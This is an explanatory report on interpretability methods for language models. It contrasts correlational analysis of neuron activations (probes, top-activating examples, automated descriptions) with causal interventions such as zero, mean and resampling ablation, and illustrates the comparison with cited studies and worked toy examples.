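# Causal interventions on neurons in language models, compared with correlational analysis of their activations

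## Neurons and the difference between observing and intervening

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Most current models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. Much of a transformer's computation takes place in small units called neurons. A neuron outputs one number, its activation, for each piece of text the model processes. Researchers have two ways to find out what a neuron does. They can record its activation on many texts and look for what correlates with it, or they can overwrite the activation with another number, let the model finish its computation, and compare the output with that of an unaltered run.

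Researchers recorded the activations of neurons before they began intervening on them. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice of recording to 1986, when Rumelhart and his co-authors inspected every weight and activation of a small network by hand. Language models later grew far too large for that, and in the late 2010s researchers relied heavily on probes, which are classifiers that predict a property of the text from the activations. Experiments that forced neurons on or off appeared around 2017. The approach became popular after a 2020 study by Vig and colleagues, which scored neurons by their causal effect on the output.

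What does a correlation between a neuron's activation and a property of the text or the output show about the neuron's role in the computation? Which causal claims does intervening on the same neuron support, and which does it leave open?

### How a transformer predicts the next token

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text "The parents", it assigns every token in its vocabulary, including "are" and "is", a probability of coming next.

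*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions. Each token starts as a vector, a fixed list of numbers that the model learned in training. This vector is the initial value of the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Each layer adds two vectors. Its attention block computes one from the residual streams at the current token and the tokens before it, which lets information about an early word reach a later position. Its MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron", also called a "feed-forward network") computes the other from the residual stream at the current token alone.

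After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix that has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

Many experiments compare just two answers. The margin between them is the logit of one minus the logit of the other. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so at a margin of 2, "are" is about 7.4 times as probable as "is". Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use this measure on the open model Llama 3.1 8B, with pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent". A change that raises both logits equally doesn't affect the margin, so the margin measures only the model's preference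 between singular and plural.

### The neuron and its formula

Inside the MLP block the output is a sum with one term per neuron:

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₘwₘ

Here x is the residual stream at the current token, after a step that rescales it to a standard size, and m is the number of neurons in the block. The activation of neuron i is aᵢ, and wᵢ is its write vector, which the neuron multiplies by aᵢ and adds to the residual stream. Training fixes the write vectors, so only the activations change from one text to the next.

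In the older design the activation is

aᵢ = f(rᵢ · x)

where rᵢ is a vector of input weights, the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing, and f is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed a way of reading the formula that has become common. The input weights are a key, the write vector is a value, and the block adds each value to the extent that the text matches its key.

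Most current models have a gated version, which *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced under the name SwiGLU:

aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (rᵢ · x), with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The neuron now has two vectors of input weights, gᵢ for the gate and rᵢ for the linear part, but the sum over write vectors is unchanged. Swish is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z, with a shallow dip below zero in between. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the open models with SwiGLU, and Google's Gemma uses the closely related GeGLU.

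Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can have a strongly negative activation when the gate is open and the linear part is well below zero. The neuron then subtracts its write vector from the residual stream. The sign of the activation is a convention, since flipping the signs of both rᵢ and wᵢ reverses every activation but leaves the neuron's contribution the same. A list of the texts with the highest activations therefore omits those on which such a neuron has strongly negative activations.

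Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of a layer's output. This report follows Ferrando and colleagues, who use it only for the values that come straight out of the nonlinear function. They give a mathematical reason for the narrower sense. If the block were purely linear, one could rotate its hidden coordinates, undo the rotation in the next matrix and get the same output, so no single coordinate would be special. A nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately rules this out. This makes the neuron a reasonable unit to study, but only a reasonable one, because many neurons are polysemantic (they activate on inputs that seem unrelated).

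Because the residual stream is a sum, the part of the margin that comes straight from one neuron has a simple form:

aᵢ × (wᵢ · d) / s

where d is the column of the output matrix for "are" minus the column for "is", and s is the factor by which the model rescales the final residual stream. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, derive the same expression for whole layers, with s held constant. A neuron whose write vector is perpendicular to d adds nothing to the margin by this route, however large its activation. It may still matter by a longer route, because the attention and MLP blocks of later layers take the changed residual stream as their input. To measure the sum of all routes, one has to run the model.

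### The forward pass as a causal graph

Researchers treat a forward pass, one run of the model from prompt to logits, as a structural causal model, a framework that Judea Pearl developed for causal questions. Such a model has outside variables, whose values come from elsewhere, inside variables, and an equation that computes each inside variable from its direct causes. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. In the version of McGrath and colleagues, the prompt is the outside variable, every activation and logit is an inside variable, and the equations are those of the network. No arrow runs from a later layer to an earlier one, or from a later token to an earlier one. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) credits this treatment of language models to Vig and colleagues in 2020 and Geiger and colleagues in 2021.

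Asiaee (2026) points out in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that the graph's activations and output are deterministic once the prompt and the intervention are fixed, and that randomness enters only when a researcher samples prompts or interventions from a larger set.

Observing means running the unaltered network on sampled prompts and recording how its variables vary together. If N is a neuron's activation and M is the margin, the observational quantity is E[M | N = n], the average margin over the prompts on which the neuron's activation is n. A probe's accuracy is also observational, because it depends only on how variables vary together.

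Intervening has its own symbol, the do-operator. The expression do(N = n) means: delete the equation for N, put the constant n in its place, keep every other equation and recompute everything downstream. The arrows into N disappear, so the prompt no longer has any say over it. E[M | do(N = n)] is then an average over all the prompts, including those on which the neuron would have taken some other value. On a single prompt x, the effect of the intervention is the difference between the margin in the normal run and the margin in the altered one:

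M(x) − M(x | do(N = n))

If n is the neuron's value on another prompt, this difference is the indirect effect of switching prompts, meaning the part of the effect that passes through the neuron.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts questions into Pearl's three levels: whether A correlates with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. For instance, a description that predicts when a neuron activates on new text is evidence only at the first level, however accurate it is.

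### What full access to the model makes easier

A doctor who gives a patient a drug cannot observe how that patient would have fared without it. Medical researchers therefore compare groups. In a trial, they assign the drug at random, so that the groups differ only by chance, and they learn its average effect. When they cannot run a trial, they use records, in which sicker people may be more likely to receive the drug, and they can correct only for measured differences.

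With a language model, the researcher can run the same prompt twice, changing only the value of one neuron in the second run. Subtracting one output from the other gives the effect of that change on that prompt. McGrath and colleagues call this "almost the opposite" of most real-world causal analysis, because the researcher has the complete causal model down to the individual parameter. The researcher can also read every variable at once and carry out long chains of interventions quickly. The difficulty is that the model has an enormous number of parameters with no obvious meaning.

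Joshi and colleagues are less confident about the third level. They hold that claims about what the same prompt would have produced under an unobserved intervention "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems too pessimistic for a claim about setting one neuron to a stated number, since anyone with the weights can carry out the intervention and observe the output. Their caution is more justified when the claim concerns a concept. To find out what the model would have done if it had represented the subject as singular, a researcher must first know which activations to overwrite and with what values, and the network's equations do not provide that information.

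Complete knowledge of the graph also makes some causal findings uninformative. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that intervening on a single neuron reveals a causal link to all the neurons downstream of it, which reproduces the architecture the researcher already had. In medicine, it may be worth running a trial to learn whether a drug has any effect at all. In a network, it is almost certain that a neuron has some effect on later values, so the informative results are how large the effect is, on which output and for which prompts.

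A claim about plural subjects in general is a claim about an average over prompts, which researchers have to estimate from a sample because they can't run every prompt. Asiaee applies a standard bound to determine how large the sample should be. If the score lies between 0 and 1 and the number of runs is fixed in advance, ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) random draws are enough to estimate the true average to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a precision of 0.05 at 95% confidence, that comes to 738 runs, which cost little compared with a clinical trial. The estimate applies only to the set of prompts and the kind of intervention that the researcher sampled from.

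### Why correlations between neurons still mislead

This access does not make a correlation better evidence of causation. Two variables are confounded when a common cause makes them vary together, even if neither affects the other. Confounding is common in networks because all the neurons in an MLP block take the same residual stream as input, so whatever an earlier layer has written there can drive many of them at once, along with the output. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about whole layers, whose activations may predict a behaviour accurately because something earlier in the network affects both.

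Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare a probe to an instrument that measures ripples in a pond. If someone throws block letters into the pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) makes the same distinction between information observable in activations and information that the model causally uses.

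*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained linear probes on each layer of BERT, an older language model, to tell whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and then did the same with 100 copies of BERT whose weights were random. The probes on the real model beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but none was statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. The result shows that a probe can do well on information that was already in the words and that the network preserved. It does not show that BERT makes no use of sentiment, and the probes used whole layers rather than single neurons.

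### Two neurons that look the same

A small invented case separates the two kinds of evidence completely. Let A and B be two neurons in the same block. Each has activation 1 when the subject of the sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular. The margin of "are" over "is" follows the equation

M = 2A + 0B

(A real model would have a negative margin for singular subjects. Subtracting 1 from the equation would supply that and alter none of the differences below.)

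| Run | A | B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, unaltered | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Singular subject, unaltered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plural subject, A set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plural subject, B set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Singular subject, A set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Singular subject, B set to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An observer sees only the first two rows. In those rows, a probe can read the number of the subject perfectly from either neuron, and each neuron correlates perfectly with the margin. The other rows require an intervention. Setting A to 0 on a plural subject lowers the margin by 2, while setting B to 0 changes nothing. In symbols, E[M | B = 1] − E[M | B = 0] is 2, but E[M | do(B = 1)] − E[M | do(B = 0)] is 0. For A, both differences are 2. The correlation therefore matches the causal effect for A but not for B, and an observer could not tell this from the first two rows.

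On every unaltered prompt A equals B, so the equations M = 2A, M = A + B and M = 2B all fit equally well, however many prompts are collected. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data do not determine which equation is correct. An intervention that sets A to 0 on a plural subject distinguishes the equations, because it lowers the margin by 2 under the first, by 1 under the second and by 0 under the third.

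The usual remedy for confounding does not work here either. A medical researcher who suspects that severity of illness distorts a comparison will compare treated and untreated patients who are equally ill. Here the confounder is the subject's grammatical number, and B is always 1 when the subject is plural, so there is no prompt with a plural subject and B at 0 to use for comparison. Real neurons seldom track one property so exactly, but holding the whole prompt fixed creates the same problem, because it fixes every activation in the network.

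Setting B to 0 does not change the model's choice between "are" and "is", but the neuron may still affect some other choice, such as that between "their" and "its". A claim that a neuron has an effect, or has none, is always about a particular output.

The intervention works by producing a combination, A at 0 and B at 1, that no ordinary prompt produces. This is harmless in the toy case, because the equation is stipulated to hold for all values. In a trained network, the later layers may respond to such a combination in ways that have little to do with how they normally operate. Arora and colleagues raise this concern about setting neurons to zero, and in their main tests they instead set each neuron to its average activation over a dataset.

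## Observational studies of activations

Observational studies never produce the unnatural combinations of activations that an intervention can, but it is difficult to turn millions of recorded numbers into a statement about one neuron. Researchers first did this by reading texts that strongly activated a neuron, then by training probes, and since 2023 also by having another language model write the statement.

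### Reading the texts that activate a unit most

In the simplest design, which needs no labels, the researcher runs the model over a corpus, records one unit's activation at every token, and looks for a pattern in the text. Because a large corpus is too long to read in full, researchers usually sort the text by activation and read only the top passages, called the maximally activating examples.

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs, a recurrent design that was common before the transformer, to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code. They studied the LSTMs' memory cells, which carry a number forward from one character to the next, by colouring each character of the text according to the value of a single cell. One cell's value started high on each line and fell with every character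 until the next line break, so the cell counted line length. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or inside the parentheses after an "if".

One quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. The researchers suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. The colouring is good evidence that the network's state records whether a quotation is open, but it does not show that the cell affects the prediction of the closing mark. Karpathy and colleagues also found that the LSTM predicted characters that require long-range information better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters. This shows that the network as a whole uses such information, but not which cells supply it.

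The pattern a reader finds may depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined coordinates of a hidden state, the vector that BERT's last layer computes for a marker in front of each sentence. The sentences with the highest values on coordinate 221 looked like song titles in one dataset and described events with dates in another. Across four datasets, the study found an average of 2.5 patterns per coordinate. Directions chosen at random in the same space looked just as meaningful as the coordinates.

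The study attributes the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors and to the narrowness of common corpora. Similar sentences tend to have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close to each other, and a reader will notice something they share. In a different corpus, different sentences will be furthest along that direction. The result for random directions may apply less well to MLP neurons, because a nonlinear function is applied to each neuron separately but not to each coordinate of a hidden state. The dependence on the corpus is a problem for both.

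*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the neurons it studies may not be subject to the illusion. Each neuron promotes one particular next token, and its examples come from at least two of the smaller datasets that make up the Pile. This is a fairly weak safeguard, and the paper accepts that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

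A list of top examples also omits weaker activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) describes an early-layer neuron in a 70-million-parameter model that activates on many unrelated word sequences, such as "prime factors". Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". A researcher who saw only that list would conclude that the neuron detects a fragment of German.

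Averaging a neuron's activation over all occurrences of each vocabulary token shows more fully what the neuron responds to. With this method, neurons that had seemed to track the names of athletes in one sport turned out to activate on words about that sport in general, except the hockey neuron, which appeared to be a neuron for Canada.

### Ranking neurons with a probe

A probe replaces the reader's impression with a score on labelled data. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used probes to rank individual neurons, by which they meant coordinates of the hidden state in LSTM networks for translation and language modelling. They took 20,000 sentences in which every word had a label, such as its part of speech, and recorded the hidden state z at each word. They then trained a linear classifier, which has a vector of weights θ for each label and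 gives the label the score θ · z. Training minimised the classifier's prediction error plus a penalty:

λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first term pushes most weights towards zero, which makes the important neurons easier to pick out. The second spreads weight over groups of correlated neurons instead of concentrating it on one neuron in each group. The researchers ranked the neurons for a label by the absolute size of their weights.

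The words that most activated some top neurons shared a clear theme. For neuron 1925 in a translation network, nine of the top ten words were names of months and the tenth was "presidential". Information about months was concentrated in a couple of neurons, while information about nouns and verbs was spread over several dozen.

To test the ranking, the researchers set all but a tenth of the neurons to zero in the classifier's input. Accuracy on English parts of speech fell from 93.5% with all neurons to 69.8% with the top tenth and 15.8% with the bottom tenth. When they retrained the classifier on only the remaining neurons, it reached 89.1% with the top tenth and 80.6% with the bottom tenth. The zeros entered the classifier and not the translation network, so the test supports the ranking only as an account of what the classifier relies on. The retrained scores indicate that even the lowest-ranked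 neurons contain much of the part-of-speech information. Antverg and Belinkov (2021) also showed, in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, that a strong probe can score well even with a deliberately bad ranking.

The 93.5% score is also only 1.9 percentage points above the study's baseline of 91.6%, which comes from giving every word its most frequent tag, without any neural network. A probe that only recognised each word from the hidden state and learned its usual tag would therefore do nearly as well as one that used grammatical information in the activations.

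Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this kind of memorisation with a control task. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary a tag from the same set of 45 parts of speech and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang reported the following results for ELMo, a recurrent language model.

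| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, and it can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so its high accuracy is weak evidence that the hidden state encodes grammar. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

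Other researchers have questioned the measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) obtained 74.48% on random tags with a method that its other tests had shown to add little of its own. It disputes the assumption that success on a control task must come entirely from the probe. The objection has some merit, because random tags are easier to learn when the model's vectors make the word easy to identify. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of training data or a complicated classifier scores worse, even if its final accuracy is high.

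Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by using only the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, their average lead was 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B.

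Random word tags rule out memorised words as the explanation for high selectivity, but the probe may still be reading some other property that usually accompanies the target. The claim in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property" is therefore slightly too strong.

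### Small sets of neurons that suffice

Another way to limit memorisation is to restrict how many neurons the probe can use. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that could use at most k neurons. They studied MLP neurons in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested for more than 100 properties, from programming languages to the occupations of people named in the text.

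A layer has too many subsets of neurons to try them all, so the researchers first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between inputs with and without the property being studied. They then trained a probe on many of these neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights and trained again, repeating this until only the chosen number, k, remained. For small k, they could also use an optimisation method that provably finds the best subset of the neurons it searches.

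With k = 1, where the probe used a single neuron, the method found neurons that seemed to be dedicated to one context, such as French text. In the one-billion-parameter model, one neuron activated on "return" in Go code but not in code in other languages. Detecting compound words took more neurons. Three neurons in one layer each activated on "social security" and on many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. A probe may need several neurons because the model spreads one property over polysemantic neurons, or because the property is a combination of simpler ones. For example, a probe for living female soccer players might need one neuron for each part of the description.

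The researchers scored probes on precision, the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall, the share of true cases that it finds. Together, these scores can show how a neuron's activations differ from the researcher's label. One neuron in the largest model had high recall but low precision for passive verbs. The researchers inspected it and found that it activated on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and some participles.

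Even high scores on both measures can mislead when the property is rare. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.95. But in the raw counts, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the others were section headings. Suppose, for example, that one token in 1,000 belongs to a title, and that a neuron activates on every title token and on one in 1,000 of the others. In a test set with equal numbers of title and non-title tokens, its precision is 99.9%. In a million tokens of ordinary text, it activates on 1,000 title tokens and 999 others, so its precision is about 50%.

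The choice of negative examples matters for the same reason. If a dataset contrasts politicians' names with random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will appear to be specific to politicians. A sparse probe may also omit important neurons that are redundant within the dataset. In the invented case of neurons A and B, a one-neuron probe could just as easily select B, which has no effect on the margin.

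### Descriptions written by a language model

A probe tests only the properties that a researcher has thought of and labelled. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, removed this restriction by giving the work to GPT-4, in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
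2. Given the description but not the activations, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation at each token of a set of excerpts.
3. The score measures how well the predicted activations correlate with the real ones, with 1 for perfect agreement.

OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about one in 300, scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored poorly. The company acknowledged that even a high-scoring description might fail on unfamiliar text, because it was "simply describing a correlation". It also pointed out that describing a neuron as activating on full stops omits what the neuron does, which might be to signal that the next word needs a capital letter or to help count sentences.

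*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to the same descriptions, treating each as a claim that the neuron activates on all texts that refer to some concept and on no others. Even the descriptions assigned the highest confidence had high error rates.

Automated descriptions had improved considerably by late 2026. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger model than GPT-2. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description, which a judge model then used in several tests. In the detection test, the judge predicted whether the neuron would activate in a given passage and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

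However, random text is an easy contrast. A description that mentioned only Colorado would separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron activated equally on passages about Utah. The figure is also a poor guide to how well the judge would find a rare pattern in a large corpus. If the neuron activated in one passage in 1,000 and the judge erred on 5% of passages both with and without activation, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every correct detection.

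The simulation test is more demanding. The judge predicts the neuron's activation token by token, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. These predictions repair 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Bills and colleagues' score measures how well a description matches the shape of the activations, whereas this score depends mostly on correctly predicting the activations that affect the output. The test therefore includes an intervention, although the descriptions concern when the neuron activates.

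In another test, the judge used the description to write new passages, and these activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This partly addresses the concern about datasets, because the description led to effective inputs outside the corpus. The test cannot rule out that other kinds of text also activate the neurons.

Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons exert most of their influence on later computation when their activations are in the top or bottom 3% of their observed range. If so, overlooking weak activations is less serious than it seemed. Relying on the top 20 examples is still a mistake, because 3% of the activations in a corpus of 300 million tokens is nine million.

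In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the study, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the study's conclusions depend on which texts it used. The writer asks for tests on nonsense text, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn within the prompt.

A description of when a neuron activates can also miss which tokens it promotes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) discusses a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the neuron's activations does not mention John. The neuron promotes the name when its activation is negative, and a list of its highest activations omits those cases.

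### What a good correlation establishes

If a probe predicts a property from a neuron's activation on new texts from the same source, and clearly beats both a simple baseline and a suitable control, then for texts of this kind the activation carries information about the property that this type of classifier can decode. The result does not show that the neuron tracks only this property, that the relation holds for other kinds of text, or that later layers use the information. A failed probe shows even less, because a different classifier might succeed.

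Observing activations is enough for some purposes, such as detecting a kind of text, where it does not matter whether the model uses the neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they write, without training a classifier. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search by keyword or similarity, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

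Observation also covers far more neurons with the same amount of compute. One run of GPT-2 on a prompt gives the activations of all 307,200 neurons, while ablating each neuron separately on that prompt takes 307,200 runs. Gurnee and colleagues regard causal methods as too slow or too coarse to locate specific properties precisely in large models, and use probes to choose which neurons to study more closely.

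Overwriting an activation cuts the neuron off from its inputs, so the intervention can't show what normally activates it. To find that out, researchers have to vary the text and record the activation. They also need some idea of what to test before they intervene. Without the coloured text, hardly anyone would have thought to ask whether resetting one particular memory cell makes a network end its lines later.

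## Switching a neuron off (ablation)

Ablating a neuron in a transformer means overwriting its activation with a number that represents the neuron's absence. Researchers can't simply remove the neuron, because the later layers always receive some number from it. They mostly use zero, an average, or the neuron's activation on a randomly chosen other input. This choice can determine whether the neuron appears to matter at all.

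### Three replacement values

Let N(x) be the neuron's activation on prompt x and M(x) the margin. The three kinds of ablation measure these differences:

- Zero ablation: M(x) − M(x | do(N = 0))
- Mean ablation: M(x) − M(x | do(N = μ)), where μ is the average of N over a reference set of prompts
- Resampling ablation: M(x) − M(x | do(N = N(x′))), where x′ is another prompt drawn at random

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on each of four prompts and 7 on a fifth, so its average is 3. Suppose also that each unit of activation adds 1 to the margin.

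| Value written | Question | Fall in margin if the neuron was at 7 | Fall in margin if the neuron was at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | What if the neuron gave no signal? | 7 | 2 |
| 3 (average) | What if it gave its usual signal? | 4 | −1 |
| Its value on another prompt | What if it gave another input's signal? | 5 | 0 or −5 |

A negative fall means that the margin rose. On a prompt where the neuron's activation was 2, three of the four possible draws replace it with another 2 and change nothing, while the fourth replaces it with 7 and raises the margin by 5.

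*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, explains the difference by splitting a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average. For a neuron, this gives N(x) = μ + δ(x). Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). On the fifth prompt, 3 of the 7 points lost under zero ablation come from removing the average and 4 from removing the deviation. If a neuron has the same activation on every prompt, mean ablation and resampling have no effect, but zero ablation may have a large one.

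This neuron also never outputs its average value of 3. Resampling avoids that problem, but the result depends on which value is drawn, so researchers need to average over many draws.

### The number units of a recurrent network

Early work on language models often ablated a unit by setting its activation to zero. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) did this in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* to find out how a network makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", although "car" is closer. The network was an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia text with no special training on agreement. A unit here is a memory cell with its gates, not an MLP neuron.

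The researchers fixed each unit at zero, one at a time, and measured how often the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They used 600 sentences for each combination of sentence pattern and grammatical number. Zeroing a unit consistently reduced accuracy to around chance for only two units, on the harder sentences, in which another noun or a name comes between the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number. Zeroing unit 776 had this effect when the subject was plural, and zeroing unit 988 did when it was singular. In the table, a dash means a loss in accuracy of less than 10%.

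| Sentence | Unaltered (%) | Unit 776 at zero (%) | Unit 988 at zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys near the car greet … | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet … | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars greets … | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets … | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

The choice of sentences affected the result. On a mixed set of sentences from a natural corpus, zeroing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%. Zeroing unit 988, the singular unit, had no comparable effect, so a researcher who tested only these sentences would have missed it.

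On easy sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", ablating any single unit did little harm. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten more units that track the number of the most recent noun. Zeroing all ten reduced accuracy on the easy sentences significantly more than zeroing random sets of ten units (they tried 1,000 sets). A network may therefore use information such as the subject's number even when ablating one unit that carries it has little effect. Other units may carry the same information, or later components may make up for the loss (self-repair).

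The study also used correlation to choose what to ablate. The researchers trained a regression to predict from the activations how deeply each word was nested in the sentence's structure, then selected the units with unusually large weights. Zeroing these units together hurt agreement across an intervening noun more than zeroing most random sets did, with p-values from below 0.001 to 0.052. The activity of one of them, unit 1150, was high from the subject to the verb and dropped abruptly afterwards. Its connections to units 776 and 988 push their gates towards keeping the stored grammatical number and ignoring new input. The case for the number units is strong because recordings, ablations and connection weights all support the same account.

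Zero was probably a sensible value for ablated units in this network. The input gate of each number unit opens mainly for subjects of one grammatical number, so the unit's cell is also close to zero in some ordinary sentences. Not every neuron takes values near zero in ordinary sentences.

### Twelve neurons with nearly constant activations

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes a group of neurons for which zero is a very unusual value. In the first of the paper's two studies, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, ten questions about capital cities. Each question came after three solved examples and offered two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". The margin compared the correct letter with the other one, and every intervention acted only on the last token of the prompt.

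Yavuz looked for important neurons in layers 14 and 21. He estimated the effect of zeroing each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the margin (how fast the margin changes with the activation), then measured the effect of zeroing each one separately. He selected the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect, and replaced the activations of all 12 at once.

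| Intervention | Median fall, as a share of the normal margin |
|---|---|
| The 12 neurons set to zero | 27% |
| 12 random neurons set to zero | 0% |
| The 12 neurons given their values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| The 12 neurons given their values from a question with the other correct letter | −1% |
| The 12 neurons given their average over other capital questions | 0% |

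The 12-neuron group looks convincing by the usual standards. Zeroing it has a clear effect, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers has almost none. Yavuz also measured all 4,096 subsets of the group and found that each subset's effect was almost exactly the sum of its members' effects (R² = 0.99). Rephrasing the questions barely changed the ranking of the subsets. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%, compared with −1% for random neurons.

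Yet the answer to a question about Paris hardly changes when the neurons receive the values they have on a question about another capital, because the two sets of values are almost the same. A neuron's activation on one question typically differed by 0.12 from its average on the others, while the typical size of an activation was 2.53. Setting such a neuron to zero therefore changes its activation about twenty times as much as switching questions does.

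The selection method favoured neurons of this kind because its estimate multiplies the gradient by the whole activation. A neuron with a large constant activation can therefore score highly even if it never responds to the question. An estimate based on the difference in activation between two prompts would have given such a neuron a score near zero.

The model still depends on the constant signal, perhaps because later layers need it as a constant term to process the question normally. The signal probably does not work by adding directly to the logit of the correct letter. A fixed activation times a fixed write vector would favour the same letter whichever was correct, but the same neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on every question, even after Yavuz swapped the options.

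*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a more extreme case of the same pattern. It examined a few coordinates of the hidden state whose values are enormous but vary little relative to their size. These coordinates are not MLP neurons. On a set of Wikipedia articles, setting them to zero raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to infinity in one model and 5,729 in another. Setting them to their averages gave perplexities of 5.47 and 4.88. The models depend heavily on these values being present, but not on how they vary from one text to another.

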